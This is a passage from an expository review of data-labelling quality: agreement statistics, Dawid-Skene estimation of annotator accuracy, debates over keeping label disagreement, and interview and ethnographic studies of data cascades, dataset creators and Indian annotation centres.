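To see what happens to validity, suppose that 10 of the comments are hateful, meaning that they attack people for belonging to a group. Under the original guideline, both annotators label five of these "hate", and the other five are among the splits. On each split, one annotator is right, so 95% of the labels are correct. Suppose also that only six of the 10 hateful comments contain a slur. Under the new rule, the 18 comments that both annotators label "hate" include these six and 12 harmless ones, such as one in which a victim quotes what someone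 shouted at her. The four hateful comments without slurs are among the 80 that both label "not hate".

| | Original guideline | "Any slur counts" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 69% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels | 95% | 83% |

Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for such scores. By that standard, the original labels fail and the worse ones pass.

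Averaging repeated measurements reduces random scatter (a reliability problem) but not an error they all share (a validity problem). For example, if annotators rate phone damage from 0 to 100, a flawed guideline might make every rating 10 points too high on average, with individual ratings scattered around that level with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error of the average of n annotators' ratings is then 10² + 20²/n. The typical error falls from about 22 points with one annotator to 13 with five and 10 with 100. Agreement scores reflect only the scatter, so they don't reveal the shared 10-point error.

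Low kappa doesn't prove that labels are bad either. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of comments. If half the comments are hateful, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are, it is about 0.25, because they would agree more often by chance. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a more extreme figure of −0.053 for annotators who are 90% accurate, but they treat 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. They are still right that high agreement is not necessary for good labels, and that it is not sufficient either, since two annotators who always give the wrong answer would have a perfect kappa.

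They also point out that teams rarely report how uncertain these scores are. For the original 100 comments, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.12 to 0.77, using a standard approximation. A team that compares two guidelines on a sample of this size could easily mistake chance variation for improvement. The team also needs to draw the sample at random, because agreement on a few easy batches reveals little about the rest of the dataset.

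In its original form, kappa compares two annotators who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0.45 for the 100 comments under the original guideline, almost the same as kappa.

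The difference matters more when the labels are points on a scale. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with seven of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names for categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The labels are the same each time, but the last two calculations treat a disagreement between 2 and 3 as smaller than one between 1 and 4. A team should therefore choose the calculation that suits the task before it sees the agreement scores.

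### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how accurate each person is even when nobody knows the true answers. They developed it for errors in patients' medical records, and it became a standard method for combining crowdworkers' labels. It works like this:

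1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating that guess as correct, calculate how often each annotator gives each label to hateful comments and to harmless ones. Calculate the share of comments that are hateful as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is hateful, giving more weight to annotators whose labels are more informative.
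4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A comment with a 70% probability of being hateful now counts as 0.7 of a hateful comment and 0.3 of a harmless one.

For each annotator, the rates from step 2 form a small table called a confusion matrix. The original paper's abstract describes the procedure as "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example of step 3 in which the majority label is probably wrong. Adapted to comments, their example assumes that 20% are hateful. Ana flags 75% of hateful comments but also 40% of harmless ones. Ben flags 65% and 30%, and Cem flags 90% and 20%. On one comment, Ana and Ben say "hate" and Cem says "not hate". If the comment is hateful, the probability of this pattern is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, which the model multiplies by 0.2 because a fifth of comments are hateful. That gives 0.00975. If the comment is harmless, the same calculation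 gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the comment is hateful is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three annotators called it hateful. Ana and Ben often flag harmless comments, and Cem rarely misses a hateful one.

An annotator can be biased and still useful, because the model can correct for a known bias. But an annotator who labels comments "hate" 90% of the time regardless of their content provides no information, so their labels have no effect on the estimates.

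A team can calculate annotators' accuracy without an answer key by measuring how often each pair agrees. Suppose Dora, Eli and Fay make independent errors and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on hateful and harmless comments alike. Dora and Eli agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comments. Dora and Fay agree on 66%, and Eli and Fay on 62%. If two annotators have accuracies a and b, then 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The three pairs give three equations for three unknowns, so the team can recover 90%, 80% and 70% from the agreement rates alone.

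Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the team has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong. With only two annotators, the team has one equation for two unknowns and needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had this problem because it used two language models to classify code comments. It set the starting error rates with 400 gold labels from people.

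The method also assumes that every item has one true label, that each annotator has fixed error rates, and that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states these conditions formally. The last assumption is the most easily violated. Suppose Eli and Fay had the same trainer and picked up some of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of comments although neither has become more accurate. The estimated accuracies are now 75% for Dora, 97% for Eli and 82% for Fay. Dora is the most accurate of the three but appears to be the least accurate because she doesn't share the others' mistakes. Torrance (1994) reports the same pattern for medical tests, where such methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of independent ones.

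A shared guideline can cause this problem, and language models trained on much of the same text might have it too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining several models that label the same items and make different kinds of errors. Closely related models may make similar errors.

Difficulty also matters, since everyone makes more mistakes on hard items. *Whose Vote Should Count More* describes a model that estimates each image's difficulty and each annotator's skill. In this model, the probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's skill and β is the image's ease. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an image with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1.

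These methods can save money if used carefully. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowdworkers' labels per sentence for the meanings of 45 words, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. The model produced high-confidence labels for most sentences, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. Those confidence levels are reliable only if the model's assumptions hold. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips, used the method to decide how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in them were. The resulting labels are the best estimate of how the annotators read each clip, but they may miss boredom that doesn't show.

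### Matching the remedy to the problem

Collecting more votes and combining them better helps with some labelling problems but wastes money on others. Harvey and colleagues tried to distinguish the two kinds of problem by reviewing 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026. They found many recommended practices but few accounts of how teams decided what to do, so they also interviewed ten researchers in North America, five of whom had worked on legal data.

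They list decisions at every stage from preparing the data to choosing the final labels, and several bear directly on the calculations above. A team has to decide whether annotators should discuss items or work alone. Discussion may clear up misunderstandings, but the resulting labels are no longer independent, so a majority is weaker evidence than it appears. A team that uses gold labels has to choose items that represent the whole concept. Two interviewees warned that checks based on unrepresentative items will systematically miss problems.

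The team must also decide whether to discard poor labels and, if so, whether to do it by item or by annotator. Discarding the ten split comments from the original 100 would raise kappa from 0.44 to 1 without correcting any labels. The team also has to set pay and decide whether to test annotators before hiring them, whether to record how sure they are, and which agreement score to use. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published scores, many of them mathematically equivalent, with no settled threshold for a good result.

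They add subjectivity and identity to error, ambiguity and impossibility as sources of trouble. The remedies below are theirs, and most of the examples apply their definitions to comments.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator judges comments by keywords instead of reading them | Give feedback, retrain the annotator or remove their labels |
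| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the case | The guideline doesn't cover slurs in quotations | Rewrite the guideline or change the categories |
| Impossibility: the data doesn't contain the answer | A comment says "they all deserve it" below a deleted post | Recover the missing context or drop the item |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or beliefs | Annotators differ over whether a joke about a religion is hateful | Clarify the guideline or change the categories |
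| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the label | A crowdworker uses a chatbot to answer a survey of what people prefer | Remove labels from outside the intended group |

All five can lower agreement, so a team can't tell them apart from an agreement score. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which separates missing information from unclear instructions. They also suggest asking the same people to label some items again, to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. If an annotator contradicts her own earlier labels, carelessness is a likely cause. But an annotator who has settled on her own reading of an unclear rule may label as consistently as one with firm beliefs, so the team will probably still have to ask her why she chose the label.

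Eight of the ten interviewees checked validity informally by looking through some of the labels. This can catch obvious mistakes, but they didn't document or publish the results. Harvey and colleagues recommend more deliberate checks, such as whether a guideline covers the whole concept. "Any slur counts" would fail because it leaves out hateful comments without slurs. Another is whether labels contain information they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of language-understanding datasets in which a model could identify who had written an example, which suggests that the data captured annotators' habits as well as the task.

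Some interviewees thought labels were valid if a model trained on them made accurate predictions. Accuracy is evidence of validity only if the predictions are tested against something independent of the labelling rule. A model trained on labels made with the slur rule will do very well on a test set labelled with the same rule.

The weakest part of the scheme is its remedy for subjectivity, which is to clarify the guideline. This makes sense if the team wants everyone to apply one standard, but a stricter guideline removes the differences in judgement that the team needs to see if it wants to know what different people find hateful.

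### Whether to keep disagreement

Every calculation above assumes that each comment has one right answer, an assumption that many researchers who work on language data now question. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from what she calls human label variation, where more than one answer is plausible. She accepts that a single truth makes sense for a question such as whether an image contains a bird. But if someone is asked whether everything is okay and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," reasonable people could take this as a yes or a no.

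Plank describes two camps. One tries to resolve variation in labels by combining them into a single answer or discarding items with low agreement. This approach is still common, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the assumption of a single true label has long dominated machine learning. The other camp keeps the individual labels and may train a model on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If all ten annotators label one comment "hate" and six of the ten label another "hate", majority vote gives both comments the same label, while soft labels of 1.0 and 0.6 preserve the difference.

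The case for resolving disagreement is strongest when much of it is error. A soft label of 0.8 gives a model the same training target whether a fifth of people see the comment differently or one annotator in five clicked the wrong button. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is still an open problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) formalises the distinction by writing annotator i's view of item j as μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the shared answer and δ_ij is that person's departure from it. The label the person gives may also differ from their own view by mistake. With one label per person per item, the two kinds of difference look identical, so estimating them separately requires repeated labels or further assumptions.

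The case for keeping annotators' disagreement is strongest when most of it isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two sets of preference ratings for language models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Even so, major public preference datasets use one annotator per example or reduce several ratings to one. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model trained on such data may reproduce only the majority's perspective. If 30% of users find a type of comment hateful, majority vote will usually label it harmless, and the final dataset won't show that anyone objected.

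Keeping annotators' disagreement doesn't always produce a better model. When Plank reviewed the evidence in 2022, learning directly from individual labels had shown more promise for images than for text, and few studies had compared the methods across different tasks. But discarding disputed items wastes data and can make a model perform worse.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a team should decide before labelling begins whether annotators will apply one standard, spelled out in the guideline, or use their own judgment. They call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means that someone misapplied the instructions or that the instructions are inadequate, while under a descriptive one it may be what the team wanted to find.

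They illustrated the difference with an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, which were given in detail. A control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

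| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the control group, asking people to apply criteria did not produce agreement by itself, so the detailed guideline probably caused the increase. People who had only a definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. The experiment shows that a guideline can make people apply a standard consistently, but it did not test whether the standard was good. A detailed guideline based on a poor standard, such as "any slur counts", might have produced just as much agreement.

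Treating disagreement as noise is right when there is a fact to find, such as whether a phone's screen is cracked, or when a client has chosen a rule and needs the model to follow it. For example, a social media company may have a written policy on hate speech. Its annotators may think the policy is wrong, but their opinions shouldn't change the labels. People can still challenge the policy, and writing it down at least lets them see it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which rule they applied to each item. This helps if the company later drops a rule, such as one on slurs, because it can find the comments that the rule affected without relabelling everything.

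Keeping disagreement is right when the dataset is meant to measure people's judgments, such as which answers users prefer or whether a joke offends one group much more than another. Teams can also keep it when they need a single decision. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, but it could remove anything that at least 30% of users find hateful. It could then change the threshold later, which it couldn't do if the dataset contained only majority votes.

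A team that wants to know what a population thinks needs far more labels per item than one that wants to correct mistakes. If 60% of users find a comment hateful, a random group of five will have a majority for "not hate" about 32% of the time. With 100 annotators, the estimated share will usually be within about ten percentage points of the true one, but at $0.10 a label, $6,000 covers only 600 comments. The annotators must also be representative of the users whose views the team wants to know.

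## Interview evidence on early data faults that surface late

Agreement scores can't reveal a mistake that all the labels share, so a team may learn of it only after people start using the model. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed went back to earlier steps whenever they found a problem, but problems that nobody notices do more damage. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) call the result a data cascade, meaning compounding harms that begin with an early data fault and show up late in a project.

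They compare the consequences to technical debt, software engineers' term for the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. If the phone company photographs only clean phones, it saves time in the first month. If the model then fails on greasy ones, the company has to collect new photographs, label them, retrain the model and deal with customers who received wrong offers.

The six researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. All were building AI for fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, lending, farming and wildlife protection. Just over half worked at startups. In interviews of about 75 minutes, participants described where their data came from, how they judged its quality and what happened when it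 was poor. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade and 45.3% two or more.

### Two cascades from cause to discovery

One cascade involves models that detect eye disease in images. Developers often collect training images under controlled conditions, because clean images help a model score well. If the test images come from the same collection, they are clean too, so the score doesn't show how the model performs on flawed images. In clinics, dust gathers on lenses, and small specks on the images were enough to make such models miss the disease. One interviewee in India said that errors get through if nobody services the eye-imaging equipment every 12 months. An interviewee in West Africa pointed out that a patient whose disease the model misses may go blind.

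Sambasivan and colleagues combined several people's remarks into this account, so it explains how such a failure happens but doesn't document one project from start to finish. A few practitioners dealt with the problem by deliberately adding noisy images to the training data. The model needs some blurred images if clinics are going to send them, even though they look like defects to someone cleaning the dataset.

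The other cascade happened to one team in India, which had trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers objected that the predicted places were wrong. The developers investigated with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The area already had too few patrollers, so sending them to the wrong places risked leaving other places open to poachers.

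A test on the team's own records could not have revealed this. Suppose 200 attacks take place and the records contain 50 of them, mostly near roads. The team trains the model on 40 of the recorded attacks and tests it on the other ten, and it predicts nine, a score of 90%. If it predicts 90% of all the recorded attacks but none of the unrecorded ones, it finds only 45 of the 200, or about 23%. Patrols that followed its predictions would also record more attacks near roads, so a later version trained on those records could have the same gap.

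### The four triggers

Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades by trigger. The numbers of people below are calculated from their percentages, and one person could report several triggers.

| Trigger | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) | All (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy or changing physical conditions | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 (54.7%) |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 (43.4%) |
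| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 (32.1%) |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 (20.8%) |

The researchers call the most common trigger "physical world brittleness". Examples include dusty lenses and traffic cameras that shift slightly in bad weather, which stops a model from detecting violations. A landslide model that compared pictures from before and after an event mistook clouds and new houses for landslides. Human behavior also changes, so an AI model built on the first day of the COVID-19 pandemic would have needed completely different assumptions by day 100.

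Developers run into trouble when they have to decide the right answer in a field they don't know. Many interviewees worked with experts, but mostly to collect data or find out why a model had failed. One had used insurers' past decisions on claims as ground truth and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong.

Data collectors and machine-learning teams have conflicting incentives because the collectors often get extra work and little in return. One wildlife researcher needed a location every five minutes, but the collectors often forgot to change a setting and recorded one every hour. In a health project, doctors cut 25–30% of the recordings too short for the analysis. A community health worker told a startup founder that her pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. Some field workers made data up. Higher pay didn't always solve the problem, since large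 payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

One medical robotics team lost four months of data because of poor documentation, after collaborators changed the format without understanding how the team used it. An aquaculture team working in a Nordic ocean kept such thorough notes that an entry about a lunch break later helped explain a fault and save much of the dataset.

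Three of the four triggers were most common among the African interviewees. African and Indian interviewees mostly collected data from scratch with local partners, while Americans more often reused existing sources such as satellite images. That may explain why so few Americans reported conflicting rewards, but the groups are so small that one more American reporting them would have raised the share from 12.5% to about 19%.

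### Why the warning comes late

Teams had no standard way to measure data quality, so they judged it by the model's accuracy, which they could measure only after collecting the data, labelling it and training a model. Accuracy also depends on the whole system, so a fall from 92% to 85% could be caused by a camera, a new hospital, the season or the labels. When accuracy fell, some teams adjusted the model's settings instead of looking at the data.

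Experts usually became involved after the model had performed badly. Teams often discovered documentation faults by chance, while looking through examples. Cascades from physical conditions almost always appeared after deployment and took the longest to surface, up to two or three years.

The teams with the fewest cascades ran models often, worked closely with experts and partners, kept clear records and monitored incoming data. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that most cascades are avoidable. That is plausible, but these teams may also have had more money, more time or easier access to experts, which the researchers list as conditions for avoiding cascades.

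In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary for Google's research blog, Sambasivan (2021) calls for standard measures of how fully and accurately data represents the world, which would let a team find faults before training. But a team can't calculate what share of poaching attacks its records contain without learning about the missing ones from someone else, such as the patrollers.

### What the 92% counts

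The percentages are shares of interviewees who reported a problem, not shares of projects that had one. If each person had worked on five projects, and each project independently had a 40% chance of a cascade, about 92% of people would have met at least one, even though 60% of projects would have had none. The paper calls the 92% "prevalence", which readers could easily mistake for a share of projects.

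The paper is also unclear about the 45.3%, describing them in one place as having had two or more cascades in a given project and in another simply as having experienced two or more. The consequences of cascades ranged from wasted time to harm to patients and communities, so the 92% figure doesn't indicate how serious the typical case was.

### Shortcuts in well-known datasets

People who publish datasets for others make many of the early choices that lead to cascades. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 such creators between July and September 2022. Their datasets included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; C4, a filtered collection of web text; and LAION-5B, a huge collection of images paired with text. Four challenges came up in every interview: scale, limited resources, reliance on shortcuts, and uncertainty over who was accountable.

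Many dataset creators first tried to collect as much data as possible. Some hoped that a large amount of good data would outweigh the bad. This can work for scattered mistakes but not for a fault that affects the whole collection. One creator of C4 said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit, especially by hand. At Common Crawl, the person responsible preferred improving future crawls to cleaning up old ones, though others still use the old ones.

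Lack of time and money shaped IKEA Assembly, a dataset of people putting furniture together. The team wanted equal numbers of men and women but recruited mostly from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. It kept the data it had instead of paying to collect more.

*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a second paper from the same interviews, reports that an off-the-shelf program for estimating body posture did worse on the women in this dataset. It attributes this to the imbalance, but the program was trained on other people's datasets. The team suspected that those datasets contained too little variety in clothing, such as headscarves. If so, the fault began in those datasets, and the imbalance in IKEA Assembly only made it harder to see. For example, a program that is right on 90% of images of men and 70% of images of women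 scores 80% on a balanced test but 85% when only a quarter of the images show women.

The shortcuts creators admitted to often let them avoid making or checking a judgement. To remove pornography from C4, the team used an unedited public list of obscene words because editing it would have meant imposing the team's own beliefs, but this still imposed the beliefs of whoever wrote the list. Later research, which Orr and Crawford cite, found that the filter disproportionately removed text by and for minorities, including health information for LGBT people. One creator called the method "boneheaded" but had thought it probably wouldn't hurt the model, since most standard tests don't mention sex, though such tests also couldn't have detected the loss of this text.

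The creators of TweetEval, which combines several sets of labelled tweets, didn't check them for bias because most had already appeared in publications. A creator of GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, considered frequently cited datasets to be "implicitly community vetted". But many of the researchers who cite a dataset may have assumed that someone else had checked it. Creators also have a reason not to disclose faults. One said that papers that discuss their limitations get rejected more often because reviewers copy the limitations into their reviews.

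Nobody on the nine-person team that made C4 for the language model T5 saw the dataset as their responsibility. Other creators left legal questions to lawyers and let users decide what was appropriate. Knowing Machines, the research project behind the interviews, argues that all four challenges distance creators from their datasets and make it harder for them to feel in control.

Some creators did catch faults early. A member of the team behind WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, looked through them and noticed black bars caused by a mismatch between coordinate systems. The team had also written code that could rebuild the whole dataset, which made errors easier to correct.

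### Trade-offs in datasets meant to be fair

People who had made fairness a goal also had to compromise, which suggests that a lack of concern for fairness isn't the only reason for the compromises. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 such people between November 2023 and March 2024 for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. Participants used their own definitions of fairness, which covered the diversity of the data, the treatment of the people involved and whether others could freely use the resulting dataset.

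The first decision was how large the dataset should be. One participant said that nobody could find everyone in a billion face images and ask for their consent. Even if their addresses were known, spending one minute on each of a billion people would take more than 9,000 years of full-time work. A smaller dataset makes consent feasible, but another participant doubted that people would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some participants therefore concentrated on smaller datasets for testing models.

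Participants often wanted finer categories than their data could support. One used a single category for Asia despite knowing how much the region varies. Another could not include non-binary people because the medical records didn't identify them. Legal limits on automated collection also caused delays. One participant spent two years downloading data by hand because the source did not allow scraping.

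During collection, diverse data was not always available. One participant found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find images from the Middle East and African countries. A team can pay people there to take new photographs, but it may first have to give them smartphones. One participant objected to using generated images, which seem cheaper, because they would still follow the distribution of the original data.

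Offering money didn't always attract the right annotators. One participant offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and still had trouble recruiting them. Data vendors could supply annotators but might withhold their identities, locations or exact pay. A curator could then pay for a diverse, fairly paid group without being able to check that the vendor had provided one.

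At the evaluation stage, participants who wanted to preserve different opinions worried that reviewers would treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. Similarly, one participant said that quality filters removed African-American and Hispanic-American ways of speaking because the English looked imperfect.

Faults could also develop after a dataset was released. To avoid copyright trouble, some participants published links to images instead of the images themselves. Links break over time, and a dataset becomes unbalanced if they break more often for some groups. Suppose a dataset starts with 500 images from each of two regions, and three years later 450 from one and 300 from the other are still online. A team that trains on the remaining images gets a 60:40 split, though the documentation may still describe an equal one.

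### Comparing the three samples

| | Sambasivan and colleagues | Orr and Crawford | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 53 developers in high-stakes fields | 18 creators of influential datasets | 30 curators of datasets meant to be fair |
| Employers | 28 startups, 16 large companies, 9 academic | 12 universities, 4 non-profits, 2 companies | 23 universities, 4 companies, 3 institutes or think tanks |
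| Location | India, US, four African countries | Two-thirds US; the rest UK, Europe and Australia | 19 Northern America, 8 Europe, 3 elsewhere |
| Recruitment | Developer groups, mailing lists, contacts, referrals | Highly cited datasets, contacts, referrals | Authors of public datasets, social media, mailing lists, referrals |

The three studies cover different parts of the process, and none followed a fault from the person who introduced it to the people it affected. Many of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had seen a model fail in use and could trace the failure back to the data. The dataset creators knew about the early compromises but usually didn't know what those led to. Zhao and colleagues report that participants couldn't track who used their datasets, and one learned of a misuse only when a researcher wrote to ask about confusing results.

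All three studies found people making important decisions as they went along. In high-stakes projects, developers discarded, corrected or merged data, sometimes without asking an expert. A creator of WorldStrat said there were no real guidelines for the common problems. A participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues couldn't recall seeing any for fair datasets, but the researchers point out that such guidelines exist and often appear outside the main machine-learning conferences. Part of the problem is that guidelines don't reach the people who need them, though even good ones wouldn't tell a curator how much diversity to give up for consent.

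### Does low status cause bad data?

The studies also agree that data work earns too little recognition. Sambasivan and colleagues took their title from a healthcare developer in India who said that everyone wanted to do the model work. They argue that new models lead to publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track or reward. Clients and funders hesitate to pay for careful collection, and university courses use small, clean datasets, so students get little practice with messy ones. People under pressure therefore take less care with data, and the faults surface later.

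Several interviewees described parts of this chain. Some had inflated a model's performance for client demonstrations, and one participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues called data "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research. But the interviews can't show how many faults better rewards would prevent, partly because people whose work goes unrewarded have good reason to blame the rewards. A well-paid, respected team could still overlook the dust in distant clinics, and more prestige for developers wouldn't help the community health worker who earns 3,000 rupees a month.

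Recognition for dataset work has also grown somewhat. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a track for datasets and tests in 2021, and Orr and Crawford's participants welcomed it. Zhao and colleagues still heard complaints about low status more than two years later, and they say few other venues prioritise datasets. Their participants also struggled to fund maintenance, which publishing a paper doesn't fund.

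### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that experience and regulation haven't removed the problem. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on AI for cars and other safety-critical uses. The study found that data faults still spread through projects, even in organisations with mature development practices.

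Data faults have become harder to trace in self-driving software, partly because some newer systems use a single model that turns camera images into driving commands. In older systems, separate parts detected objects, planned a route and controlled the car, so engineers could look for the part that had failed. With a single model, they have to run experiments to find out whether the data or the model caused the car's mistake. One participant described how an uneven mix of regions in the training data showed up as a directional bias in the model's behaviour.

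Another participant analysed car crash data. The most violent impacts destroy the recording equipment, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still miss the worst tenth, which this participant estimated to include 95% of the fatal accidents. As with poaching, the records omit the cases that matter most. Here, though, more data from the same equipment would not fill the gap, so the team would need another source, such as accident investigations.

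Gopinath and colleagues add an organisational cause that the argument about status largely leaves out. Teams were responsible for their own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Better rewards for each team wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the fault may lie in what one team assumes about another's work.

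*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union between April and December 2025 and found a similar gap. One participant said upstream teams didn't always know what mattered for the model. Another said that by the time data arrived, nobody really knew who had checked it.

These participants also described models that did well overall but much worse for particular groups. If a group makes up 5% of users and the model's accuracy for that group falls from 95% to 75%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Fixing the problem could require new data, but one engineer said the business still wanted the model live, so the decision became a negotiation.

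Fear of audits and fines under European law motivated most participants to care about data, but the pressure often came too late to prevent faults. One engineer's team traced where its data had come from only when something went wrong. A participant at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Once some teams had legal approval, they felt free to do as they liked until the next major review. The threat of fines made data work more urgent at certain moments, but participants still described the work as largely invisible and unrewarded.

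### What recruitment and memory may distort

The three earlier studies recruited partly through personal contacts or referrals, and the two newer ones through professional networks. People who know each other may have had similar experiences, and those with strong feelings about data are probably more willing to spend an hour talking about it. Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people, of whom 95 didn't reply, 51 declined and 28 didn't qualify. Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 of the 47 creators they approached and found that employees of private companies were generally reluctant to take part.

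*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports that it was still hard to recruit people who worked on generative AI, because the subject was sensitive and competition was intense. All 19 practitioners in its first round of interviews were in the United States.

The studies are not fully independent either. Zhao and colleagues based their initial categories partly on earlier literature, and their paper and Orr and Crawford's both cite Sambasivan and colleagues on the low status of data work. Some interviewees may also have read the Sambasivan paper. The agreement between the studies is still evidence, but it is weaker than it would be if the same number of people had been interviewed in fully independent studies.

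Interviews can overstate or understate how often early data faults cause later failures. People remember a project that collapsed better than one that worked, and the cause of a failure seems more obvious and avoidable in hindsight than it did at the time. Watching teams at work might have corrected some of this, but the pandemic prevented Sambasivan and colleagues from doing so. Interviewees also can't report faults they haven't discovered. If a cascade takes three years to appear, a developer who deployed a model in 2019 could have told the interviewers in 2020 that everything was fine.

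## What observers saw in annotation centres and research labs

The pandemic kept Sambasivan and colleagues from watching teams at work, but other researchers did so before and after it. Most of them used ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or years in a workplace, watching people, asking what they are doing and sometimes joining in. A manager interviewed about how her centre labels products will probably describe the guideline and the quality checks. An observer sitting with the annotators also sees one of them tilt his screen towards a colleague and ask whether a bottle is Coke or Dr Pepper.

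### Two annotation centres in India

For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two centres that label data for AI companies. One researcher made four visits of a week each between June and August 2022 and spent 160 hours observing eight teams. She sat beside annotators, attended training sessions and meetings, and talked to people at lunch and on the bus. She spoke with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers, and held nine longer interviews with senior staff.

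Both centres got their work from a company the researchers call Data Futures, which finds clients and passes projects to six centres in smaller cities and towns. Most annotators were recent graduates in their twenties. Some matched products so a client could compare prices, and others outlined buildings on maps. A team of nearly 100 worked for shops without tills, correcting the bill when the AI system couldn't tell what a shopper had taken. Their corrections also became training data.

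Clients paid either for a fixed number of tasks or for a fixed number of people. The client with the shops set the number of annotators for each shift and changed it every week, usually asking for the most at night, when American shops were busy. On other projects, annotators entered their finished tasks in a spreadsheet every hour. A typical announcement was that they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 in the past hour. Team leads could also use these counts to spot a slow tool or a confused annotator before the whole day was lost.

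The centres counted mistakes too. Whenever a checker changed a label, the centre recorded the original as the annotator's error. This was fair when the annotator had been careless, but the centre also recorded an error when the guideline was unclear and the annotator had read it differently from the more senior checker. Managers combined errors, speed and attendance into a performance score from 1 to 4. Part of the score was for "goodwill", which included helping teammates and not taking unplanned leave.

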